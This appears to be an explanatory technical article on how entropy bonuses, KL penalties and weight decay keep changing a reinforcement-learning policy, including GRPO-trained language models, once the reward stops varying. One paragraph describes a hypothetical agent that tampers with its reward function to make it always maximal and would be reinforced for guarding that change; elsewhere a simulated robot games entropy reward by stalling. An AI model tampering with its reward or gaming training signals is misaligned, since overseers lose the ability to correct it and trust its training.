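# How entropy bonuses, KL penalties and weight decay keep moving a reinforcement learning policy after its reward stops varying

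## What still changes a policy when its reward is constant

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. Engineers usually add other terms to the training formula, called regularizers, which depend on the system itself and not on how well it did the task. An entropy bonus favors keeping several actions likely, a KL penalty discourages departure from an earlier version of the system, and weight decay shrinks the system's internal weights. As long as some actions earn more than others, the regularizers mostly temper the effect of the reward. If every action earns the same, the reward no longer favors any action, and further training keeps changing the system in whatever direction the regularizers set.

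The rule by which the system chooses its actions is its policy. In each situation the policy gives every possible action a probability. Usually a neural network computes these probabilities in two stages. It first produces one unnormalized score per action, the logit $z_a$, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

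For a policy with two actions, A and B, logits of 2.2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Logits of 7.2 and 5 give the same probabilities, because only the difference between the logits matters.

A language model is a policy too, and its action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of models trained on random rewards, writes the probability of a whole answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An implementation can therefore treat a whole answer as a single action, and many do.

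### The training objective

With an entropy bonus and a KL penalty added to the reward, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximize

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r] + \tau\, H(\pi) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[r]$ is the average reward of the actions the policy samples, and the coefficients $\tau$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two regularizers.

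Entropy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$, measures how widely the policy spreads its probability across actions. The example policy has an entropy of 0.325. An even split between A and B would have 0.693, the maximum for two actions, and a policy certain of A would have zero. An entropy bonus therefore favors less certain policies.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the policy with a second one, the reference policy:

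$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

If the reference gives A probability 0.7 and B probability 0.3, the divergence of the example policy from it is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3), or 0.116. The divergence is zero only when the two policies agree. Swapping the two policies gives 0.154, so their order matters. In language-model training, the reference is typically a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

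Weight decay usually sits outside this formula. The optimizer shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every step and then adds the step along the estimated gradient $\hat g$ of the objective:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta + \eta\,\hat g$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay coefficient. The shrinkage happens whether or not $\hat g$ contains any information about the task.

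Few training runs use all three. Lambert notes that KL penalties have become less common as the field has moved toward reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a language model on answers that a program can check, and that many RLVR setups turn the penalty off. Some algorithms subtract the KL penalty from the reward before computing anything else, while the standard form of GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, keeps it as a separate term. "Constant reward" here means that the task reward is constant before any KL penalty is subtracted.

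### Why a constant reward drops out

To raise the average reward, training needs its slope with respect to the weights. The policy-gradient identity supplies it:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(a)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a)\, \big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \ln\pi(a)$ is the direction in weight space that makes action $a$ more likely, and the reward decides how far to go in that direction. Now let every action earn the same reward $c$. Since $\pi(a)\nabla\ln\pi(a) = \nabla\pi(a)$, the right-hand side becomes

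$$c\sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi(a) = c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a) = c\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The action probabilities sum to one for any weights, so no change of weights can make every action more likely at once. The expected policy gradient from a constant reward $c$ is therefore zero, whether the policy always earns full marks or always earns nothing.

The updates from a constant reward cancel only on average. In the two-action example, sampling A with a reward of 1 pushes A's logit up by 0.1 (times the learning rate), and sampling B pushes it down by 0.9. A comes up nine times as often, so these balance out over many samples, but each update still moves the policy. Most algorithms remove much of this noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the average reward in the situation. The remainder is the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than the policy does on average.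 Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, because the baseline's contribution also averages to zero. If the baseline equals the constant reward, every advantage is zero and the noise disappears.

GRPO gets its baseline from a group of answers. It samples, say, eight answers to one prompt, scores them, and gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

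where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When all eight answers score $c$, the numerator is $c - c$ and every advantage is zero. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give this short proof and point out that it covers two opposite situations, a group of only correct answers and a group of only wrong ones.

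One answer with a different reward is enough to restore the signal. With seven correct answers and one wrong one, the correct answers get an advantage of 0.38 each and the wrong one gets −2.65. As a policy improves, the share of groups with a signal falls, but the signal within a group does not fade gradually to zero. Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Learning on the Job* that in large groups the average size of the advantage is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate on the prompt. This average peaks at a success rate of one half and is zero when the success rate is 0 or 1.

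If answers are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $g$ is uniform with probability $p^g + (1-p)^g$. For eight answers, this is under 1% at a success rate of one half, 43% at 90% and 92% at 99%. Real training sets mix easy and hard prompts, which makes uniform groups more common than the formula gives for the average success rate. For example, if half the prompts are trivial and half are hopeless, the average is 50% but every group is uniform. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves the general inequality and reports that 69% of groups of four were uniform.

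Other measurements vary widely, partly because they come from different models and group sizes. He and colleagues put the affected share of training batches at 28 to 45%. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, logged 16,882 steps of an ordinary GRPO run on competition mathematics and found no reward variance in 58.77% of them. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% near the end. They write that only the KL term was left to guide the model in those steps.

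Whether a policy keeps changing once its reward is constant depends on the training setup. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups carried no gradient at the worst point of training, and describes the policy as "effectively frozen". That description is right only for a run without a regularizer, and even then only roughly, because all prompts share one set of weights, so updates from the remaining 15% of groups change the model's answers to every prompt.

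Suppose that in the two-action policy, A is correct and earns a reward of 1, while B earns 0. The reward then pushes A's logit up with a slope of 0.09. With $\tau$ and $\beta$ both at 0.01 and the reference still at 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy bonus pushes the logit down with a slope of 0.0020 and the KL penalty with a slope of 0.0012. The reward's push is nearly thirty times as large as the other two combined. If B also earns 1, the reward's slope drops to zero, the other two slopes stay the same, and the probability of A starts to fall.

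Some recent methods deliberately keep updating the policy when every answer in a group gets the same reward. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for correct answers that differ in meaning from earlier ones, so a group of eight correct answers still produces an update. A method by He and colleagues inserts fictitious scores into a uniform group, which shifts its mean and gives the real answers nonzero advantages. In such runs, the added bonus or scores determine the direction of the update.

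### Four ways a reward stops varying

A group of identical scores looks the same in a training log whatever caused it. But the causes differ in whether an action the policy does not currently take would have earned a different reward, and this difference matters for everything that follows.

On a solved task, the policy almost always earns full reward, but wrong answers would still earn less if they came up. At a success rate of 99.9%, more than 99% of groups of eight answers have uniform rewards, so the reward signal is rare but still present. It gets stronger again if the policy begins to make mistakes.

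Reward is also constant on a task the policy never solves. A correct answer would earn more, but the policy never produces one. The lack of signal is partly due to the algorithm, because GRPO compares answers only with each other. An algorithm that compares each answer with a fixed standard can still push the policy away from the wrong answers it sampled. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* proves that this push, taken over all-wrong groups, moves down the slope of $(1-p)^G$, the probability that all $G$ answers fail. On grade-school word problems with four answers per prompt, one such rule, called Sign, reached 73.8% accuracy, while a group-centered rule reached 28.4%. With eight answers per prompt, Sign reached 85.8% and the group-centered rule 81.7%.

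If no answer could ever succeed, $(1-p)^G$ equals one for all weights, so its slope is zero and changing the baseline recovers no gradient. The reward is then pinned, meaning it stays at a single value whatever the agent does.

A faulty grader can make the reward constant by accident, as when a test script crashes and marks every submission as passed, or a parser fails to find the answer and marks everything wrong. If a faulty grader instead assigns scores at random, the answers in a group differ in reward and GRPO makes an update every time, even though a reward unrelated to the answer has an expected policy gradient of zero. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty graders, reports that random rewards raised the score of the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a standard test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from two other families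 improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one possible explanation is that test problems had leaked into the model's earlier training. These results don't apply to a grader that always returns the same value, because GRPO's advantages are then zero and the reward produces no update.

An agent might also make its own reward constant. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical agent that receives software updates from its manufacturer, works out how to write its own, and replaces its reward function with one that is always at maximum. The paper is about designing agents with no incentive to do this, but the derivation above applies once it has happened. Every action then earns the same reward, so the reward stops reinforcing even the behavior that led to the tampering.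 However, if the agent has to keep guarding the altered function to stop the reward from dropping, the reward still depends on its actions and continues to reinforce the guarding.

### Endpoint and speed

All of this applies only to policies still in training. A policy deployed with frozen weights does not drift, even if rewards are still computed for its behavior, because drift consists of weight updates. Many language models are deployed this way. The exceptions are systems that keep learning in use, such as the online learners that Everitt and colleagues model, or the models that Hübotter and colleagues train further on practice problems after receiving the task to solve.

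If updates continue, the effect of each regularizer on a learned behavior depends on its endpoint and its speed. The endpoint is the policy the regularizer would reach if it acted alone. For an entropy bonus, this policy gives every action equal probability, and for a KL penalty it is the reference policy. Weight decay acts on the weights, so its endpoint depends on how the network computes action probabilities from them. The speed depends on the coefficient, the learning rate, the number of steps and the update rule, and it can differ by orders of magnitude between two runs with the same endpoint. A policy moving toward equal action probabilities may therefore still look unchanged when training ends.

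## Where an entropy bonus takes the policy

If every action earns the same reward, an entropy bonus takes a one-step policy to equal probabilities for all actions, and it does so for any positive coefficient. Consider a policy that chooses once among $n$ actions, where action $a$ earns $r(a)$. Training maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) + \tau H(\pi)$$

over all probabilities that sum to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the total, so every action must have the same value of $r(a) - \tau\ln\pi(a)$. This gives

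$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{e^{r(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{r(b)/\tau}}$$

Suppose that action A earns 1 and action B earns 0. The optimal probability of A is 0.731 with an entropy coefficient of $\tau = 1$ and 0.99995 with $\tau = 0.1$. If B also earns 1, both actions have the weight $e^{1/\tau}$, so the optimum is an even split at either coefficient. If $n$ actions all earn the same reward, the optimal probability of each is $1/n$.

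Entropy can also be written as $H(\pi) = \ln n - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{uniform})$. *Will it Blend?* (van Niekerk, James and colleagues, 2018) points out that an entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty with the uniform policy as its reference, plus a constant. When the reward is also constant, the KL penalty is the only part of the objective that depends on the policy, so a smaller coefficient makes the slope gentler and the drift slower but leaves the maximum where it was.

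Without an entropy bonus, all policies are equally good under a constant reward. Xu (2025) shows in *The Policy Cliff* that when several actions share the highest value, a tiny change in reward can switch the optimal policy abruptly. He proves that an entropy term makes the policy respond gradually but also makes it more random. A constant reward is a tie among all actions, so even a very small entropy bonus makes the uniform policy the single best one. The optimal policy is also close to uniform when the reward varies slightly. At $\tau = 0.01$, if A's reward is 0.001 higher than B's, the optimal policy splits 0.525 to 0.475 between them.

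The uniform policy is also the only one at which the bonus stops changing the logits. The slope of the bonus with respect to an action's logit is $-\tau\,\pi(a)\,(\ln\pi(a) + H)$. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derive the same expression without the coefficient $\tau$ and note that its sign changes at a probability of $e^{-H}$. The bonus lowers the logits of actions above this threshold and raises the logits of actions below it. For the policy with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.72, so the bonus lowers A's logit and raises B's. All slopes are zero only if every action's probability equals the threshold, which means that all probabilities are equal. A nearly certain policy has very small slopes, though, and may stay nearly certain for a long time.

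For a language model, a uniform policy produces gibberish. Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, has a vocabulary of about 151,643 tokens, according to *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026). A uniform distribution over that vocabulary would give each token a probability of about 7 in a million and have an entropy of 11.9 nats. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), too large a bonus made the distribution over the vocabulary nearly uniform, even though the reward still varied.

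Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, bounds how much reward an entropy bonus can cost. For answers of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal{A}|$, the part of the bound that comes from the bonus is

$$\tau L \ln\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{|\mathcal{A}^*|^{1/L}}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}^*|$ is the number of optimal answers. This cost is large if only a few answers are correct. If every answer earns the same reward, however, all $|\mathcal{A}|^L$ answers are optimal and the logarithm is zero. The model can lose its ability to write a sentence without losing any reward.

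### Entropy in the loss and entropy as reward

Most tasks involve a sequence of decisions, called an episode, and the situation at each decision is a state. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) names two ways of using entropy. An "entropy cost" is a term in the loss, computed at each state the policy visits. PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, uses this form, as do language-model runs that add an entropy bonus to GRPO. An "entropy reward" is extra reward at each step that counts toward the value of earlier actions. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning uses this form, most famously in soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for robot control.

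When the entropy bonus is part of the loss, it acts on each state as it does in the one-step problem. It flattens the action probabilities in that state and does not account for what happens afterwards, so if the reward is constant, the policy ends up uniform in every state it keeps visiting.

With entropy as reward, an action is also worth more if it leads to states where the policy can act randomly. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, write the gradient as two parts. One flattens the current state, as the loss term does. The other reinforces each action according to the rewards and the entropy that follow it. At the optimum, the value of a state is a smoothed maximum over its actions:

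$$V(s) = \tau \ln \sum_a e^{(r(s,a) + V(s'_a))/\tau}, \qquad \pi^*(a\,|\,s) = e^{(r(s,a) + V(s'_a) - V(s))/\tau}$$

Here $s'_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, and the value after the last step is zero. The formula assumes that each action has a definite outcome and that later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

When the reward is zero, $N(s) = e^{V(s)/\tau}$ is the number of action sequences that lead from $s$ to the end of the episode. This is because $N$ is 1 at the end, and in any earlier state it is the sum of $N(s'_a)$ over the available actions, where $s'_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. The policy takes action $a$ with probability $N(s'_a)/N(s)$, so all complete sequences are equally likely, again regardless of the coefficient.

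Making all sequences equally likely is the same as making all actions equally likely if every state offers $n$ actions and every episode lasts the same number of steps. With $k$ steps left, $N$ is $n^k$ in every state, so all actions are equally good and each gets probability $1/n$. This also holds if the outcomes of actions are random. A constant reward $c$ per step adds $kc$ to the value of every state with $k$ steps left, so it doesn't change the policy.

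The two designs lead to different policies when states offer different numbers of actions. Suppose the agent picks one of two rooms and then leaves by a door. The first room has one door and the second has three. With entropy in the loss, the agent ends up picking each room with probability 1/2. With entropy as reward, it picks the second room with probability 3/4, because three of the four possible routes pass through it.

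### An agent that may stop or continue

Episodes of different lengths have a similar effect. Suppose an agent can stop or continue at each decision, and the episode ends when it stops or after the third decision. The reward is zero and $\tau$ is 1.

With one step left, both choices end the episode, so the value is $\ln(1+1) = \ln 2$. With two steps left, stopping is worth 0 and continuing is worth $\ln 2$, which gives $\ln(1+2) = \ln 3$. With three steps left, the value is $\ln(1+3) = \ln 4$. The agent therefore continues with probability 3/4, then 2/3, then 1/2. The episode can go four ways, each with probability 1/4.

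With entropy in the loss, the agent continues with probability 1/2 every time, so it stops at the first decision in half of all episodes. Its total entropy averages 1.21 per episode, against 1.39 for the agent that receives entropy as reward. The second agent's first choice is less even because it favors continuing, which leads to more random choices later.

A positive constant reward per step lengthens episodes under both designs, because an agent that continues collects the reward more times. If continuing and stopping both earn 1, the probabilities shift as follows.

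| Design and reward per decision | Continues with 3 left | with 2 left | with 1 left | Average number of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy in the loss, reward 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Entropy as reward, reward 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| Entropy in the loss, reward 1 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 2.47 |
| Entropy as reward, reward 1 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 2.74 |

The coefficient matters again in the last two rows, where the probabilities depend on the reward per step divided by $\tau$. A reward of 0.1 at $\tau = 0.1$ therefore gives the same probabilities as a reward of 1 at $\tau = 1$, and a smaller coefficient gives the extra reward from longer episodes more influence. The earlier result that a constant reward has no expected gradient doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the total reward is the same whatever the agent does. An agent that has fixed its reward at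 the maximum for every step still gets more total reward by prolonging the episode, so training reinforces whatever postpones the end.

Language models usually receive one score for the whole answer, so a constant score doesn't favor longer answers, but an entropy bonus would eventually make almost every answer run to the length limit. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a decision process in which the end-of-sequence marker is one more action. With entropy in the loss, the policy ends up giving this marker the same chance as any other token, so an answer with a limit of 1,000 tokens would end before the limit less than 1% of the time. With entropy as reward, the marker would be even rarer, since nearly all possible token sequences are long.

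Yu, Zhang and Xu documented the pull toward longer episodes in SAC, on tasks whose reward did vary. Their simplest task, SimpleChain, was a row of five nodes. The agent started at one end and lost 0.05 reward per step, and the episode ended when it reached the other end. Actions ranged from −1 to 1, and only those of 0.8 or more moved it toward the goal. A uniform policy on this range has an entropy of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so with a fixed coefficient of 0.2 the agent received an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, more than the step penalty. It made hardly any progress in nine runs, because it gained by never finishing. With an automatically adjusted coefficient, SAC reached a perfect success rate, but later than two variants of the algorithm. One variant used entropy only in the loss, and the other kept the entropy reward but subtracted its running average.

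On a more natural task, a simulated two-legged robot earned up to 300 for walking to a distant goal and lost 100 if it fell. After about one million steps of training with SAC, the robot did the splits and stayed there. Most episodes then ran to the time limit of 1,600 steps. The robot collected entropy rewards by holding this position until the entropy coefficient had shrunk, at about 1.2 million steps. At two million steps it still hadn't fully recovered.

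When the researchers removed the ending from SimpleChain, so that episode length no longer depended on the agent, all three algorithms learned the best behavior, which fits the derivation. But SAC also did worse than the loss-only variant on two robot-arm tasks without endings, so episode length cannot explain every failure. The researchers suggested that changes in the size of the entropy reward disturb the value estimates, or that the entropy reward hides the task reward. On four standard locomotion tasks, the three algorithms learned at nearly the same rate.

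### Continuous actions

A robot's action is often a real number, such as the torque on a joint. Many policies draw it from a Gaussian distribution, and the network computes the mean and the spread $\sigma$. The entropy of a Gaussian is

$$H = \ln\sigma + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e) \approx \ln\sigma + 1.42$$

which has no maximum. Under a constant reward, the entropy bonus therefore keeps widening the spread for as long as training continues. How quickly it does so depends on the trained parameter. If the network outputs $\ln\sigma$, each plain-gradient step adds $\eta\tau$ to it, and the spread grows exponentially. If the parameter is $\sigma$ itself, the slope is $\tau/\sigma$, so $\sigma^2$ grows by about $2\eta\tau$ per step and the widening slows down without ending.

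The mean does not appear in the formula, so the bonus changes it only if the mean and the spread share weights. A robot could keep its learned mean action and still act almost at random. An evaluation that always takes the mean action, like the one Ahmed and colleagues used, would not show the added randomness.

If an environment clips each action to a range such as −1 to 1, but the algorithm computes the entropy of the unclipped Gaussian, the Gaussian's spread still grows without limit. Eventually, nearly every action is clipped to one of the two bounds.

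SAC avoids this by passing the Gaussian sample through the tanh function, which squeezes it into the range, and computing the entropy of the result. This entropy has a maximum close to $\ln 2$, the entropy of the uniform distribution. It reaches that maximum when the Gaussian has a mean of zero and a spread of about 0.9 before squeezing. More spread pushes the actions toward the bounds and lowers the entropy again. Bounding the actions gives the drift an endpoint, but the bonus now also pulls the mean toward the middle of the range, so the policy loses the learned action as well as its precision.

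The entropy of a continuous distribution can also be negative, as it is for a Gaussian with a standard deviation below about 0.24. If entropy counts as reward, negative entropy lowers the return at each further step, so the bonus favors shorter episodes instead of longer ones. Yu, Zhang and Xu describe this case too.

### Designs that aim at an entropy level

Engineers seldom want a uniform policy, so some reduce the entropy coefficient over time. In a small grid world, about a quarter of training runs ended at the worse of two goals. Ahmed and colleagues reduced this share to zero by adding an entropy bonus and decaying its coefficient. If the reward is constant, the policy stops drifting when the coefficient reaches zero, wherever the policy is at that point. Others set a target entropy and adjust the training terms to reach it. Under a constant reward, these methods differ in whether they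 can lower entropy as well as raise it.

SAC adjusts its entropy coefficient $\tau$ by minimizing $\tau\,(H - H_{\text{target}})$ over positive values of $\tau$, so the coefficient grows when entropy is below the target and shrinks when entropy is above it. In their robot tasks, Yu, Zhang and Xu used entropy targets of −0.92 or −1.61 per action dimension, which are the entropies of a uniform distribution over a fifth or a tenth of the action range. In ordinary training, the reward narrows the policy and the bonus widens it, so entropy settles near the target. Under a constant reward nothing narrows the policy, so the target is only a lower limit on entropy.

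The overshoot is easy to calculate for an unbounded Gaussian policy if $\ln\sigma$ and $\tau$ both follow plain gradients with the same learning rate $\eta$. Each step raises the entropy by $\eta\tau$ and lowers $\tau$ by $\eta(H - H_{\text{target}})$. For small steps, $\tau^2 + (H - H_{\text{target}})^2$ then stays constant until $\tau$ reaches zero. If $\tau = 0.1$ when the reward becomes constant, a policy that is exactly at the target ends 0.1 above it, and $\sigma$ grows by about 11%. A policy that starts 1 below the target ends about 1 above it, and $\sigma$ grows to more than seven times its original value. Practical implementations use other optimizers, so the size of the overshoot will differ, but the policy still ends at or above the target.

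SIREN, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, can pull in both directions. It first restricts which entropy it measures. For each token it keeps only the most probable candidates, and in each answer only the positions with the highest entropy. It then averages over these positions to get $\bar H$ and subtracts a squared error from the objective, with a strength that is written here as $\kappa$:

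$$-\kappa\,(\bar H - H_a)^2$$

The anchor $H_a$ is the value of $\bar H$ at the first training step. The slope of this term is $2\kappa(H_a - \bar H)$ times the slope of $\bar H$. The term therefore acts as an entropy bonus when $\bar H$ is below the anchor and as an entropy penalty when it is above, and its slope shrinks to zero as $\bar H$ approaches the anchor.

Under a constant reward, SIREN's term stops changing the policy once its entropy matches the anchor, and many different policies have that entropy. Suppose the two-action policy began at 0.9 for A, and the anchor is its starting entropy of 0.325. If training then made it 99% certain of A, the term would return it to 0.9 for A. If training made it 99% certain of B, the term would move it to 0.9 for B, which has the same entropy. The term can also make a policy more confident without any evidence. If the policy is at 0.55 for B when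 the reward becomes constant, its entropy is above the anchor, so the term raises the probability of B to 0.9. In a language model, the anchor fixes only the average entropy over many positions, so single positions may end flatter or sharper than they began.

An ablation by Jiang and colleagues suggests that SIREN needs its anchor to limit entropy. When they removed the anchor but kept the two restrictions on which entropy is counted, entropy rose too far even with a coefficient of 0.0001, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 46.1 to 30.6. The reward varied in this experiment but did not hold entropy down.

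Several designs for language models use a bonus that switches off. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a bonus that is active only while entropy is at or below a target of 0.2, and the model's entropy generally stayed above that level in training. On a constant reward, a policy above the target has no entropy drift, while the entropy of a policy below it rises until it crosses the target. The overshoot is at most about one step, apart from any momentum in the optimizer. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that such rules are used because a large fixed coefficient makes entropy rise rapidly and a small one has no effect. Adaptive Entropy Regularization, as *PAEC* (2026) describes it, ties the target to the initial entropy, as SIREN does, but adjusts the coefficient. Such a target is only a floor unless the coefficient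 can become negative.

Shen's method, AEnt, can let entropy rise past its target range when the reward is constant. AEnt measures entropy over a fixed share of the most probable tokens and adjusts the coefficient to keep this entropy between two limits. When the entropy exceeds the upper limit, AEnt lowers the coefficient. According to Shen, this shifts the weight to reward maximization, "which in turn consumes entropy", but maximizing a constant reward does not reduce entropy. AEnt also keeps the coefficient above a minimum, and if that minimum is positive, the entropy keeps rising until the retained tokens are equally likely.

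### Controllers that act through the advantage

Another group of controllers adds no entropy term and instead changes how strongly the algorithm learns from each answer. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in ordinary training, learning from answers with positive advantages usually lowers entropy, and learning from answers with negative advantages usually raises it. Its method, Entrocraft, uses this pattern to keep entropy inside a chosen range by discarding answers of one sign or the other. *EntroPIC* (2025) keeps all answers and shifts weight between the positive and negative ones. In its experiments, entropy settled near the target but kept falling in runs without control.

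*STARE* (2026) rescales the advantages of selected tokens when entropy is below a target. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) weakens positive advantages in groups with low entropy and negative advantages in groups with high entropy. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the entropy change in a GRPO step is proportional to the advantage. They instead drop the tokens that would change entropy the most.

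All of these controllers stop working when every answer in a group earns the same reward, because GRPO's advantages are then zero. Entrocraft keeps every answer in such a group, but an answer with zero advantage has no effect on the weights. Scaling up the advantages doesn't help either, since they stay zero. A controller could instead split answers by correctness without centering the scores. On a solved task it would then have only positive answers, and their expected gradient is also zero because they all earn the same reward. If nothing else moves the policy, it stays where it is. But if a KL penalty or weight decay is changing its entropy, these controllers cannot counteract the change through the uniform groups. In a mixed batch they can still act through the groups whose rewards differ. Because all prompts share one set of weights, this may hold the average entropy near the target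 while entropy in the uniform groups drifts.

REPO, from Petrenko and colleagues, can keep changing the policy's entropy after the reward stops varying because it adds a reward-independent term, based on each action's log-probability, to the advantage. By their formula, the change in entropy is proportional to $-\mathbb{E}[A\,L\,\pi]$, where $A$ is the advantage and $L$ is the action's log-probability minus its mean. If $A$ is zero, entropy doesn't change. If $A$ consists only of the added term $-\beta' L$, where $\beta'$ is the term's strength, the change is proportional to $\beta'\,\mathbb{E}[L^2\pi]$, which is positive until all actions are equally likely. A controller adjusts $\beta'$ to maintain a target entropy, so the policy should settle near the target if $\beta'$ can change sign, and at or above it otherwise.

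The other method, in *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026), samples answers at a changed temperature. The temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a value above 1 makes the samples more varied than the policy itself. The algorithm then multiplies each update by the raw reward, without a baseline. A constant reward no longer cancels out of the expected update, because that requires samples from the policy being trained. At a temperature of 2, the two-action policy that gives A a probability of 0.9 samples A with probability 0.75. If every answer earns 1, as on a solved task, the expected update lowers A's logit with a slope of 0.15, about 75 times the slope of an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01. A fixed temperature above 1 eventually makes the policy uniform, and one below 1 makes it certain of one action. If every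 answer earns 0, as on a task the policy always fails, the policy does not move.

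## Where a KL penalty takes the policy

A KL penalty moves the policy toward a reference that an engineer chooses, and returns it exactly to that reference when the reward is constant. An entropy bonus instead moves every policy toward a uniform distribution. This difference is large for a language model, because the usual reference is the model before reinforcement learning, which can already write sentences and solve some problems.

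### The reference reweighted by reward

With a KL penalty and no entropy bonus, training a one-step policy maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(a)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}$$

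To see why, solve this formula for $r(a)$ and put the result into $J$. The terms collect into

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta\ln Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) proves this for language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on simulating reinforcement learning for black-box agents, gives the same proof with $\beta$ written out.

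If every action earns $c$, the factor $e^{c/\beta}$ is the same for all of them and cancels against $Z$, so $\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ for any $c$ and any positive $\beta$. In the two-action example, the reference gives A a probability of 0.7. If A earns 1 and B earns 0, the optimal probability of A is 0.864 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.99998 with $\beta = 0.1$. If both earn 1, the optimal probability of A is 0.7 for both values of $\beta$.

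Only differences in reward matter, as the ratio of two probabilities shows:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

A small $\beta$ makes the optimum very sensitive to small differences in reward. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025), an NVIDIA report on long training runs, used $\beta = 0.0001$. At that value, a reward gap of 0.001 between two answers multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. So a grader that gives every answer almost the same score, plus a tiny bonus for neat formatting, does not bring such a policy back to its reference, because the scores have to be constant to within a fraction of $\beta$.

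The formula also separates a solved task from a broken grader. Suppose the reference solves a problem by algebra 20% of the time and by trial and error 10% of the time, and gets it wrong in the other 70%. Reinforcement learning has taught the policy to use algebra almost always. With a working grader and $\beta = 0.01$, the optimal policy is almost never wrong, but it uses algebra two thirds of the time and trial and error one third, because the two kinds of correct answer earn the same reward and keep the ratio they had in the reference. If the grader then crashes and passes everything, the optimum becomes 20%, 10% and 70% again, and accuracy falls to 30%. The penalty thus undoes preferences among equally rewarded answers even while the reward still works. (GRPO divides advantages by their standard deviation, which shifts the balance when rewards differ but not the endpoint when they are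 all equal.)

If every reference probability is $1/n$, the formula gives the optimum for an entropy bonus, with $\beta$ in place of $\tau$, because the bonus is a KL penalty toward the uniform policy plus a constant.

Some runs use both regularizers. Under a constant reward, the sum $\tau H - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ is largest at

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)^{\beta/(\beta+\tau)}$$

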